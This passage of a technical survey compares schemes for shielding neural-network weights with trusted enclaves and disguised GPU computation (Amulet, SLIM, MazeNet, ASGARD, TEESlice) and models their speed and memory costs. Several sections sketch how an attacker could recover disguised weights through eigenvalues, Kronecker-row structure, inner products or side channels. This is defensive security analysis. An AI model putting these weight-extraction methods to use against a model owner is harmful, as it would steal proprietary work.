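Because scaling GELU's input doesn't simply scale its output, Amulet gives R one entry equal to 1. The enclave supplies two more matrices that pick out the copy of X this entry leaves unscaled and restore the mixture. In attention layers, the accelerator processes the tokens in a random order. This works with softmax because softmax handles each token's row of scores separately. Scaling or shifting a whole row doesn't change LayerNorm's output, so Amulet disguises LayerNorm's input with a random scaling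 and shift.

The enclave takes part only at the start and end of each query. It subtracts a random matrix T from the user's input, disguises the result and sends it to the accelerator, along with a correction it has prepared to cancel T after the first layer. The accelerator runs every layer and returns a disguised output, from which the enclave releases only the final answer, such as a label. The disguised weights stay the same across queries, but the enclave draws a new P, T and set of shuffles for each one, which it can do while the device is idle.

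### What Amulet's proof leaves open

The Amulet paper states three theorems, for the network's input, its linear layers and its nonlinear layers. In each, the mutual information between the secret values and the data visible on the accelerator is zero, which would mean that this data reveals nothing about the secrets. The paper concludes that an attacker who can choose any number of inputs still learns no more than from the labels alone. The proofs assume that the masks are independent and uniformly random. They cover layers one at a time, and the paper argues that running the layers in sequence can't leak anything more.

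The proofs show that any secret matrix could have produced the disguised one, but not that all are equally likely to have done so. Suppose the enclave disguises a layer's single weight w as sw/q, with s and q drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. A disguised value of 10 is possible for any nonzero w, but is ten times as likely if w is 10 as if w is 1. TEESlice's one-time pad avoids this because it works modulo a prime, where every candidate value is equally likely. Amulet can't get the same guarantee with ordinary decimals because no uniform distribution covers all the real numbers.

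This gap alone might reveal very little about a large matrix. Adjacent layers, however, share masks, and the masks can cancel. In Amulet's attention layers, the accelerator holds disguised versions of the value weights and the output weights, and their product is

W̃ᵥW̃ₒ = N⁻¹(WᵥWₒ)N

where N is the secret mixing matrix. Multiplying by N⁻¹ on one side and N on the other doesn't change a matrix's eigenvalues. The attacker can therefore calculate the eigenvalues of WᵥWₒ exactly, up to rounding, which contradicts the claim that the accelerator reveals nothing about the network as a whole. Eigenvalues aren't enough to rebuild the weights, but an attacker could use them to check which public network the owner started from.

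The accelerator also computes softmax on the true attention scores, with the tokens in a secret order. In GPT-2, each token uses only the scores for itself and earlier tokens, so the accelerator needs a mask marking which scores to ignore. This mask reveals the order, because the first token uses one score, the second uses two, and so on.

The matrices that perform the swap before ReLU look like the most serious problem. The proof treats M₁ as uninformative because the enclave builds it from random parts:

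M₁ = Π₃(Π₁P⁻¹ ⊗ R₁)

Π₃ reorders the rows of the Kronecker product but leaves each row intact, and each row combines one row of P⁻¹ with one row of R₁. If those rows are (1, 2) and (3, 5), M₁ contains the row (3, 5, 6, 10). Its second half is twice its first half, so anyone can recover both original rows up to scale. M₂ contains Q⁻¹ and has the same structure in its columns. An attacker who learns Q up to order and scale at each layer can reduce the disguise on the weights to reordering and scaling. The resulting weights are functionally equivalent to the originals.

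Having only two exchanges per query also helps the attacker. An attacker who saves the accelerator's data from one query can rerun the whole disguised network without the enclave, which bypasses any query limit inside it. The attacker still lacks the masks on the network's input and output. For colour photographs sorted into ten classes, these masks are a 3×3 and a 10×10 matrix, or 109 unknown numbers. The attacker could try to learn them by training on a few hundred labels, far fewer than training a new network would take.

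These four weaknesses follow from Amulet's formulas, not from an experiment, so an implementation that departs from the formulas might avoid some of them. Amulet's designers didn't run any attack against it. They found that the statistics of the disguised weights were very different from those of the original and public weights, and argued that direction matching would fail because the accelerator reveals nothing. Direction matching probably would fail, since each disguised column mixes all the secret ones, but comparing statistics would not detect any of the four weaknesses.

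Nobody outside the team appears to have tested Amulet. Zhou and colleagues' September 2026 study covers seven published schemes, but not Amulet or SLIM. Collapse compares columns that stay separate, so it would need changes to work on either scheme.

### SLIM's repeated mixing

SLIM, which Wang, Guan and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, passes disguised values through several consecutive layers of a language model. Each layer's output is in the form the next one needs, so the enclave doesn't have to remove one disguise and apply another between layers.

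The mixing uses Householder matrices, which reflect vectors as a mirror does. A vector v determines the reflection:

H = I − 2vvᵀ / (v · v)

With v = (1, 2), H is [[0.6, −0.8], [−0.8, −0.6]]. SLIM arranges small matrices like this along the diagonal of a large one, so that each mixes only a small group of columns. It then reorders the columns and mixes again. With groups of four, three rounds could spread each column across as many as 64 columns. The enclave can undo each round with little computation because a reflection is its own inverse and each group is small.

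A Householder mixture can't pass through GELU or softmax intact, for the same reason that the mixing matrix in the example above fails with ReLU. Before those steps, either the values have to return to the enclave or their disguise has to change to a plain reordering. SLIM therefore reduces the enclave's work but doesn't eliminate it.

Wang, Guan and colleagues base their claim of "robust security guarantees" on their evaluations. They name no proof assumptions or specific attacks in their abstract, and no outside group seems to have examined the design. The closest independent evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues' pairwise mixing, which they didn't test against an attack designed for mixing.

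Reflections and reorderings also preserve lengths and angles. If the accelerator receives WH, the attacker can calculate

(WH)(WH)ᵀ = WWᵀ

which gives the inner products between all the rows of the secret matrix. For example, H above turns the rows (5, 0) and (1, 2) into (3, −4) and (−1, −2). Both pairs have an inner product of 5. An attacker with the public ancestor could look for the reflection that best maps its rows onto the disguised ones. If SLIM mixed the rows in the same way as the columns, the inner products would change but the matrix's singular values would not. How much this helps an attacker depends on what else SLIM adds to the weights.

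Keeping one disguise for a long time makes this kind of calculation easier. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), which protects users' prompts rather than weights, describes an earlier protocol that reorders the weights with a fixed secret permutation. If the original weights are public, an attacker can solve for the permutation. In GELO, the enclave instead chooses a new random matrix for each batch.

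### Synthetic neurons and layers

*MazeNet* (Shanker, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged and surrounds them with fake ones. It divides a network into smaller networks, runs the first and last in enclaves, and alternates between enclave and accelerator for the rest. The parts on the accelerator include their activation functions, so data crosses the boundary only between parts.

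Before sending a part to the accelerator, the owner adds synthetic neurons to its layers, shuffles them among the real ones and then adds whole synthetic layers. To make the synthetic weights look realistic, the owner draws them from distributions recorded while training the network, several times if necessary. The enclave keeps track of which outputs are real and discards the others.

MazeNet has no proof of security. It assumes that an attacker can't tell real weights from realistic fakes, that a neuron's role makes sense only in the context of the whole network, and that the cloud company doesn't know the network's architecture. But the benchmark's attacker knows the architecture and has the public ancestor, and could probably identify the real neurons by direction matching.

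The connections between layers also help an attacker tell real neurons from synthetic ones. Real layers take input only from real neurons, but synthetic layers can take input from both kinds. The accelerator runs these connections, so an attacker can see which neurons feed each layer. If a layer has 64 real neurons and 32 synthetic ones, the next real layer takes input from only the 64 real ones. The attacker can therefore choose among the visible groups instead of guessing which of the 96 neurons are real.

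MazeNet handles tampering differently from TEESlice. The cloud company signs the inputs and outputs of each part it runs, and the owner later repeats some of the calculations to check them. These checks can prove that the company cheated, but only after an active attacker has seen the result of the false values.

### Putting the accelerator inside the trusted area

A trusted accelerator can run the whole network undisguised. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, NDSS 2025) does this on an ordinary Arm chip. It does not use TrustZone, the usual choice on phones, because TrustZone's secure side typically has only 10 to 32 MB of memory and no access to accelerators.

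ASGARD runs the network in a protected virtual machine. A small hypervisor, running with more privileges than the phone's operating system, controls which parts of memory each virtual machine can read. It gives the protected machine direct access to the NPU. The NPU's memory requests go through an IOMMU, which the hypervisor sets up so that the NPU can reach only the protected machine's memory and no other device can reach that memory. Before the operating system reclaims memory from the protected machine, the hypervisor erases it.

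Moon and colleagues trust this hypervisor, the NPU and the software in the protected machine, including the NPU manufacturer's closed-source driver. They also have to trust TrustZone's secure side, because privileged software on that side can read all of the ordinary side's memory on Armv8-A chips. They don't trust the phone's operating system or apps.

ASGARD defends only against software attacks, so its threat model excludes an attacker who tampers with the NPU or the connections to it. Such attacks matter more on a phone than in a data centre, because the person trying to steal the weights may own the phone and be able to open it. Moon and colleagues say that chips with more hardware protection could support a stronger version of ASGARD.

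The prototype runs on the Rockchip RK3588S, a commodity chip that runs Android, without changes to Rockchip's or Arm's software. Any other chip would need an accelerator that has its own IOMMU and can be reset to clear data from the previous job. Because the hypervisor runs beneath the operating system, an app developer can't install it, and the device maker would have to include it.

Earlier systems for protecting accelerators on Arm devices were more limited. According to Moon and colleagues, GPUReplay can run only tasks recorded in advance, and StrongBox requires changes to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the chip. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, an extension to Armv9-A, also includes protected virtual machines, but no chip with this feature was available when ASGARD appeared.

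Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) return to TrustZone in *TZ-LLM*, which runs language models and lets TrustZone's secure and ordinary sides take turns using the NPU. Memory is another difficulty, because keeping the weights in secure memory makes inference fast but leaves less memory for the rest of the phone.

Some data-centre GPUs offer this protection themselves. Zhou and colleagues list Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations as supporting confidential computing. The owner runs the network in a protected virtual machine on the server's processor, such as one using Intel TDX, and the processor and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them. The owner must trust the makers of both chips and their firmware, but not the company that operates the server.

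*Amulet* notes that enclaves and GPUs with large secure memories are currently designed for the cloud, not for phones or laptops. Partitioned designs are therefore mainly useful on consumer devices and on servers with older GPUs.

### Leaks from a fully shielded network

Side channels remain even if only inputs and labels cross the boundary. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, NDSS 2026) showed that timing alone can reveal the architecture, though not the weights, of a network running entirely inside an SGX enclave, with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy.

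This is a small loss for an owner who fine-tuned a well-known public network, since Zhang and colleagues already assume that the attacker knows the architecture, but it does more damage to an owner whose architecture is a trade secret.

Other side channels have exposed more than the architecture. Park and colleagues cite a power-based attack that recovered weights from ReLU networks inside SGX. Intel has since made its power readings less precise when SGX is in use. Park and colleagues also cite HyperTheft, which uses patterns in the encrypted memory of AMD's protected virtual machines to build a surrogate model. The surrogate is more accurate when the attacker knows the architecture, so an attacker who can learn the architecture from timing can build a better one.

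## Enclave memory, boundary crossings and speed

Running the whole network in an enclave exposes the least but is slow. The other groupings are meant to recover some of the lost speed, and how much they recover depends on how much arithmetic stays in the enclave, how many boundary crossings there are and how much data each one carries.

### A cost model

The time for one query is roughly

time = enclave arithmetic + accelerator arithmetic + crossings × fixed cost + bytes moved ÷ bandwidth

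The fixed cost covers switching between the enclave and ordinary code and starting a job on the accelerator. Every crossing incurs it, even one that carries a single number. The enclave also needs room for

memory = shielded weights + intermediate values + pads

where the pads include the corrections that the enclave prepares in advance.

Suppose for now that crossings are free and that arithmetic runs 30 times slower in the enclave than on the GPU, the ratio Zhang and colleagues use. If the whole network takes one unit of time on the GPU and the enclave does a share f of the arithmetic, the split takes

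30f + (1 − f) = 1 + 29f

| Enclave compute share | Example | Slowdown against the GPU alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Only VGG16's activation functions | 1.4 |
| 4.95% | TEESlice's private slices, on average | 2.4 |
| 20% | A block with a fifth of the arithmetic | 6.8 |
| 82% | Enough of the last layers to match the whole-model baseline, on average | 24.8 |
| 100% | The whole network | 30 |

Small shares are already expensive. At 3.4%, the enclave's work doubles the running time.

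### When a crossing costs more than the arithmetic

In an activation-only split, each linear layer needs a round trip of two crossings. VGG16 has 16 linear layers, so it needs 32 crossings per image. Moving a linear layer into the enclave removes its two crossings, but its arithmetic then takes 30 times as long. The move saves time only if the round trip takes more than 29 times as long as the layer's arithmetic on the GPU.

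The next table applies this rule to four layers. It assumes a GPU that does a trillion multiplications a second, a connection that carries 10 GB a second, a fixed delay of 0.1 milliseconds per crossing and 4 bytes per number. These are illustrative round figures, not measurements.

| Linear layer | Time on the GPU | Extra time if the enclave runs it | Round trip saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 512 inputs, 100 outputs | 0.00005 ms | 0.0015 ms | 0.2 ms |
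| Fully connected, 4,096 inputs and outputs | 0.017 ms | 0.49 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 3×3 convolution, 512 channels in and out, 14×14 map | 0.46 ms | 13.4 ms | 0.28 ms |
| Transformer layer, 768 inputs, 3,072 outputs, 512 tokens | 1.2 ms | 35 ms | 1.0 ms |

Only the small classification layer runs faster inside. An owner who shields the other three does so for security and pays in speed.

Longer blocks therefore add more computing time than they save on crossings. Suppose a network's linear layers all need the same amount of arithmetic, and the enclave keeps k − 1 of them for each one it sends out. Compared with the activation-only split (k = 1), this divides the number of crossings by k but raises the enclave's share of the linear arithmetic to 1 − 1/k. Not counting the remaining crossings, the network runs 15.5 times slower than on the GPU at k = 2 and about 23 times slower at k = 4.

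### Testing the model on TEESlice

Zhang and colleagues timed TEESlice, which keeps small private layers in the enclave beside a public network, on a desktop with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and an Nvidia GTX 1080 GPU. They ran SGX in hardware mode, with all its protections on. ResNet18 processed 288.56 images a second on the GPU without protection and 7.67 entirely in the enclave. The TEESlice version for CIFAR-10 processed 63.81, so it was 4.5 times slower than the unprotected network and 8.3 times faster than the enclave alone.

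The enclave did 3.80% of the arithmetic, for which the model predicts a slowdown of 2.1. This prediction was too low, as were those for the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Enclave compute share | Images per second | Predicted slowdown | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.80% | 63.81 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.33% | 46.63 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| STL-10 | 3.80% | 65.24 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
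| UTKFace | 4.58% | 58.03 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

Zhang and colleagues also broke down TEESlice's running time. Data transfer took 35.61%, the slices 40.49%, the activation functions in the enclave 20.96% and the GPU 2.84%. They don't say which network these figures are for. Applying them to ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, which took 15.7 milliseconds per image, gives a rough account of the gap.

| Part of the work | Model | Estimate from the measured shares |
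|---|---|---|
| GPU arithmetic | 3.3 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Slices in the enclave | 4.0 ms | 6.3 ms |
| Activation functions in the enclave | not counted | 3.3 ms |
| Data transfer | not counted | 5.6 ms |
| Total | 7.3 ms | 15.7 ms |

The transfers and activation functions together take 8.9 milliseconds, slightly more than the 8.4-millisecond gap. The prediction includes neither, because it counts crossings as taking no time and the 3.80% share excludes activation functions.

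The other two differences nearly cancel, because the slices took longer than predicted and the GPU took much less time. The slices were slow partly because this enclave was 38 times slower than the GPU on ResNet18 instead of 30. An unprotected run probably spends most of its 3.5 milliseconds on work other than arithmetic, such as starting each operation separately, though the measured shares may come from another network.

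The enclave's slowdown relative to the GPU varied by network. On the same desktop, the enclave was 67 times slower than the GPU on VGG16 and 76 times slower on AlexNet. The enclave ran AlexNet more slowly than ResNet18, although AlexNet was the faster of the two on the GPU. AlexNet and VGG16 normally have very large fully connected layers, so memory may have slowed the enclave as much as arithmetic did.

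Zhang and colleagues report that TEESlice was on average 18.37 times faster than using the enclave alone. VGG16 accounts for much of this, with speed-ups of 27 to 47 times, because TEESlice replaces it with a version built on the lighter ResNet18. For ResNet18, where the original and TEESlice networks are most alike, the speed-up was between 6 and 8.5 times. All the TEESlice versions processed more than 30 images a second, the rate Zhang and colleagues take as the minimum for real-time use.

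The model's prediction is further off for the activation-only split. The model gives a slowdown of 1.4 for VGG16's activation functions, whereas *Amulet* cites a slowdown of 14 for Slalom on ResNet-18. ResNet-18 does less arithmetic per layer than VGG16, so transfers take up more of its running time.

### The time to undo a disguise

Counting arithmetic operations is an even less reliable guide to speed when the weights are disguised, since the enclave then does very little arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues timed each kind of disguise on a BERT layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, using a 768-token text.

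| Disguise | Time on the GPU | Time to undo in the enclave | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.23 ms | 0.87 ms | 4 |
| Permutation | 0.23 ms | 4.12 ms | 18 |
| Low-rank mask, rank 2 | 0.26 ms | 5.93 ms | 23 |
| Sparse mask | 0.24 ms | 7.43 ms | 31 |
| Mixing columns in pairs | 0.23 ms | 11.61 ms | 50 |

Undoing each disguise took longer than the GPU multiplication it protected. Undoing a permutation needs no arithmetic, but the enclave still has to move 589,824 numbers in memory, which took 18 times as long as the GPU's 453 million multiplications. Raising the rank of a mask from 1 to 4 increased the enclave's time from 3.05 to 9.51 milliseconds.

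The prototype took 923 milliseconds for a complete BERT block with ArrowCloak's disguise. Undoing the disguise took 461 milliseconds, transfers 390, applying the disguise 67 and GPU computation 6.

The prototype makes these overheads larger than necessary. Its enclave code is written in Python, runs inside Occlum (a system for running ordinary programs in an enclave), and exchanges data with the GPU through sockets, which are meant for communication between separate programs. Compiled code with shared memory would be faster, but it would still have to process every output number, and the GPU would still finish its part in a fraction of a millisecond.

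### Fitting a block into enclave memory

A shielded block also has to fit in the enclave's memory. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE*, tested TrustZone on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a small Arm computer. OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone's secure side, leaves about 30 MB for trusted applications by default on this computer, enough for about 7.5 million 4-byte numbers. By changing OP-TEE's settings, they gave a single application up to 250 MB.

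The next table shows what different blocks would need in the version of VGG16 that classifies 32×32 images. The memory column includes only the convolutions' weights, at 4 bytes each, and the last column uses the formula 1 + 29f.

| Convolutions in the enclave | Weights | Enclave compute share | Predicted slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 1 MB | 30.8% | 9.9 |
| Last three | 28 MB | 9.0% | 3.6 |
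| Last nine | 58 MB | 69.2% | 21 |
| All 13 | 59 MB | 100% | 30 |

The first layers have few weights but apply them at many positions in the image, so shielding them takes little memory but a lot of time. The last three convolutions take little time but nearly fill the Raspberry Pi's default enclave memory. Storing weights as 8-bit integers would cut their memory use to a quarter.

Intermediate values also take up memory. The output of VGG16's first convolution alone takes 12.8 MB for a 224×224 photograph. In a small transformer, a feed-forward block with 768 inputs and 3,072 hidden neurons has 19 MB of weights and biases, and a 512-token text adds about 8 MB of input and hidden values. This single block, with two linear layers and the activation function between them, therefore almost fills 30 MB.

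### Swapping layers in and out

If a network is too large for the enclave's memory, the enclave can load one layer at a time and keep the rest encrypted in ordinary storage. Liu and colleagues tried this with a fully connected network of only about 52,500 weights, which they trained on 3,000 images of handwritten digits for ten epochs in batches of 100.

| Where the network ran | Training time | Average memory | Peak memory |
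|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary side, whole network | 352 s | not measured | not measured |
| Secure side, whole network | 400 s | 2.69 MB | 3.25 MB |
| Secure side, one layer at a time | 5,972 s | 1.67 MB | 4.51 MB |

The memory figures exclude the training images. Swapping made training 15 times slower. It also raised peak memory use, because the application needs a temporary copy of each layer while moving it in or out. The peak determines whether a network fits, so swapping was counterproductive here. A version that loaded two layers at a time took even longer, 8,410 seconds, because a flaw in the program made it swap more often than necessary.

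These times are for training, which rewrites the weights after every batch. Writing a layer to secure storage was much slower than reading one. Inference only reads weights, so swapping should slow it less, but Liu and colleagues did not measure by how much.

With the whole network loaded, the secure side was 13% slower than the ordinary side of the same CPU, so TrustZone slows arithmetic only a little. The 30-fold slowdown in the cost model comes mainly from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Running the network in the enclave would therefore cause a much smaller slowdown on a phone without a fast accelerator.

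SGX has a similar memory problem. Many desktop processors with SGX reserve 128 MB for all enclaves together. When an enclave needs more, the operating system pages some of its memory out in encrypted form and brings it back later. A query uses a network's weights one layer after another, so if they don't fit, the processor may have to reload and decrypt most of them for every query. BERT-Base has about 110 million weights, or 440 MB at 4 bytes each. The laptop in the *Amulet* experiments couldn't hold any of the transformers in its enclave, so the paper has no whole-enclave times for them.

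Newer server hardware removes this memory limit. Zhang and colleagues report that Intel's TDX has 1 TB of encrypted memory. An owner with such a server can decide how much of the network to shield based on speed alone.

### Storing the pads

Pads can take more memory than weights. The enclave can regenerate the random numbers from a short secret seed, but it has to store a correction for every number that a masked linear layer outputs. VGG16's linear layers output 13.6 million numbers for one photograph, so the corrections take 54 MB at 4 bytes each. ResNet18's linear layers output about 2.5 million numbers for a photograph of the same size, so the corrections take 10 MB. ResNet18's weights take 43 MB, so the corrections for five photographs take more memory than its weights.

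An enclave can save its own memory by encrypting the corrections and keeping them in ordinary memory, but it then has to load and decrypt the corrections for every query.

The published speeds also exclude the time to prepare the corrections. On Zhang and colleagues' desktop, running ResNet18 in the enclave took 130 milliseconds per image, mostly for linear arithmetic. If the enclave prepares its own corrections, each 16-millisecond answer therefore needs roughly 100 milliseconds of preparation.

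Language models need a new set of pads for every token. In the earlier LLaMA-3 8B example, ten stored vectors and their corrections took about 0.7 MB per layer. At that rate, single-use pads for a 1,000-token answer would take more than 2 GB across the model's 32 layers, even if the enclave masked only one matrix in each.

### Crossings in language models

A language model processes a prompt in one pass but generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token must go through every layer. A model with 32 blocks and four round trips per block makes 256 enclave crossings per token. At 0.1 milliseconds each, the crossings add about 26 milliseconds to every token.

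For a single token, the transformer layer in the earlier table needs only 2.4 million multiplications. Moving it into the enclave would add about 0.07 milliseconds but save a 0.2-millisecond round trip to the GPU, so running it there would be faster. A layer with 3,072 inputs and 8,192 outputs, roughly the size in a model with three billion weights, would need 25 million multiplications, and sending it to the GPU would again save time. The gain from splitting therefore grows with the size of the model and is larger for reading prompts than for writing answers.

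*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) measured the speedup from splitting two models of about this size, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, between Intel TDX and an untrusted GPU. Its design protects users' prompts rather than weights, but data crosses the enclave boundary in the same pattern as in a design with pads. The enclave adds random noise to the vectors it sends to the GPU and removes the noise's effect from the results. The split models ran nearly twice as fast as the whole models in TDX, a much smaller gain than Slalom's 4 to 11 times on image networks.

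They also adapted Slalom to language models and found that their own design was at most 43% faster. Part of the speedup comes from adding noise that works with the model's ordinary floating-point numbers, whereas Slalom's one-time pads need integers. The noise gives a weaker guarantee than a one-time pad because they have to limit its size to keep rounding errors from affecting the answers.

### Designs with two crossings per query

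*Amulet* runs disguised activation functions on the GPU, so data crosses the boundary only at the start and end of a query. Almost all that remains in the cost model is accelerator arithmetic, which Amulet increases because each ReLU needs four extra matrix multiplications. On a laptop with a Core i7-10870H processor and an RTX 2070 Super GPU, inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on the unprotected GPU, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole network in the enclave. The slowdown relative to the unprotected GPU stayed at about 2.9 times from the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest.

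Amulet's speed advantage over sending ReLU to the enclave shrinks from about 3 times to 1.5 times in its tests as layers get wider, because the number of extra multiplications grows faster than the amount of data that would otherwise cross the enclave boundary.

The extra matrices also take up ordinary memory. ResNet-18 grew from 43 MB to 56 MB, and ResNet-50 from 90 MB to 266 MB. After the first query, the enclave takes 6 milliseconds to prepare each new query for ResNet-18 and 0.7 seconds for BERT. If BERT queries arrived continuously, preparation alone would limit the laptop to about 1.4 queries a second.

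SLIM, which passes mixed values through several layers of a language model, also reduces the number of crossings. This probably matters for mixed weights because undoing the mixing is slow. Zhou and colleagues found that undoing a single round of pairwise mixing took 50 times as long as the GPU's multiplication. SLIM uses other matrices and several rounds, so this timing is only a rough guide to how long its unmixing takes.

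The cost model predicts that ASGARD, which runs the whole network on a trusted NPU, will be nearly as fast as an unprotected network. Its main drawback is that the phone must reserve memory for all the weights and intermediate values while the network runs.

### Published speeds side by side

The table collects the reported results. Years refer to publication.

| Design | What the enclave computes | Hardware | Network | Reported speed |
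|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom (2018) | Activation functions | SGX and a GPU | Image networks | 4–11× faster than whole network in enclave |
| OP-TEE test (2023), Liu and colleagues | Whole network | Raspberry Pi 3B | Three fully connected layers, training | 13% slower than ordinary side; 17× slower with one layer loaded at a time |
| TEESlice (2023) | Slices and activation functions | SGX, Core i7-8700, GTX 1080 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 4.5× slower than GPU; 8.3× faster than whole network in enclave |
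| TensorShield (2025) | Selected weights | Mobile development board | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 2.4× faster than whole network in enclave |
| Amulet (2025) | Start and end of each query | SGX, Core i7-10870H, RTX 2070 Super | 12 image and language networks | 2.8–4.8× slower than GPU; 8–9× faster than whole network in enclave, image networks only |
| ArrowCloak, as timed by Zhou and colleagues (2026) | Activation functions and undoing the disguise | Occlum enclave and a GPU | One BERT block, 768 tokens | 923 ms |
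| MOSAIC (2026) | Everything except the masked linear operations, on a trusted GPU | One trusted and three untrusted H200 GPUs | A large language model | 479 ms per token on the untrusted GPUs, 43 ms on the trusted one |
| SpliTEE (2026) | Everything except the outsourced multiplications | TDX and a GPU | Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B | Nearly 2× faster than whole model in TDX |

The rows don't form a ranking, because slowdowns against a GPU depend heavily on which GPU the researchers used. The TEESlice tests used a GTX 1080, which dates from 2016. If a newer GPU ran unprotected ResNet18 ten times faster, TEESlice would speed up only slightly, because the GPU accounts for less than 3% of its running time. Its slowdown would therefore rise from 4.5 to about 44.

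Comparisons against running the whole network in an enclave vary less in this respect, but they depend on how well the researchers programmed the enclave. The speedup also looks larger for networks that don't fit in the enclave's memory, because paging slows the baseline.

The measured slowdown of a single design can vary between tests. The Amulet team also ran TEESlice on their own laptop and found Amulet 2 to 3 times faster. That puts TEESlice between 6 and 14 times slower than the unprotected GPU, compared with 4.4 to 6.2 times for ResNet18 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. An owner choosing a design would have to time the candidates on the target device, including the time to prepare the pads and disguises.
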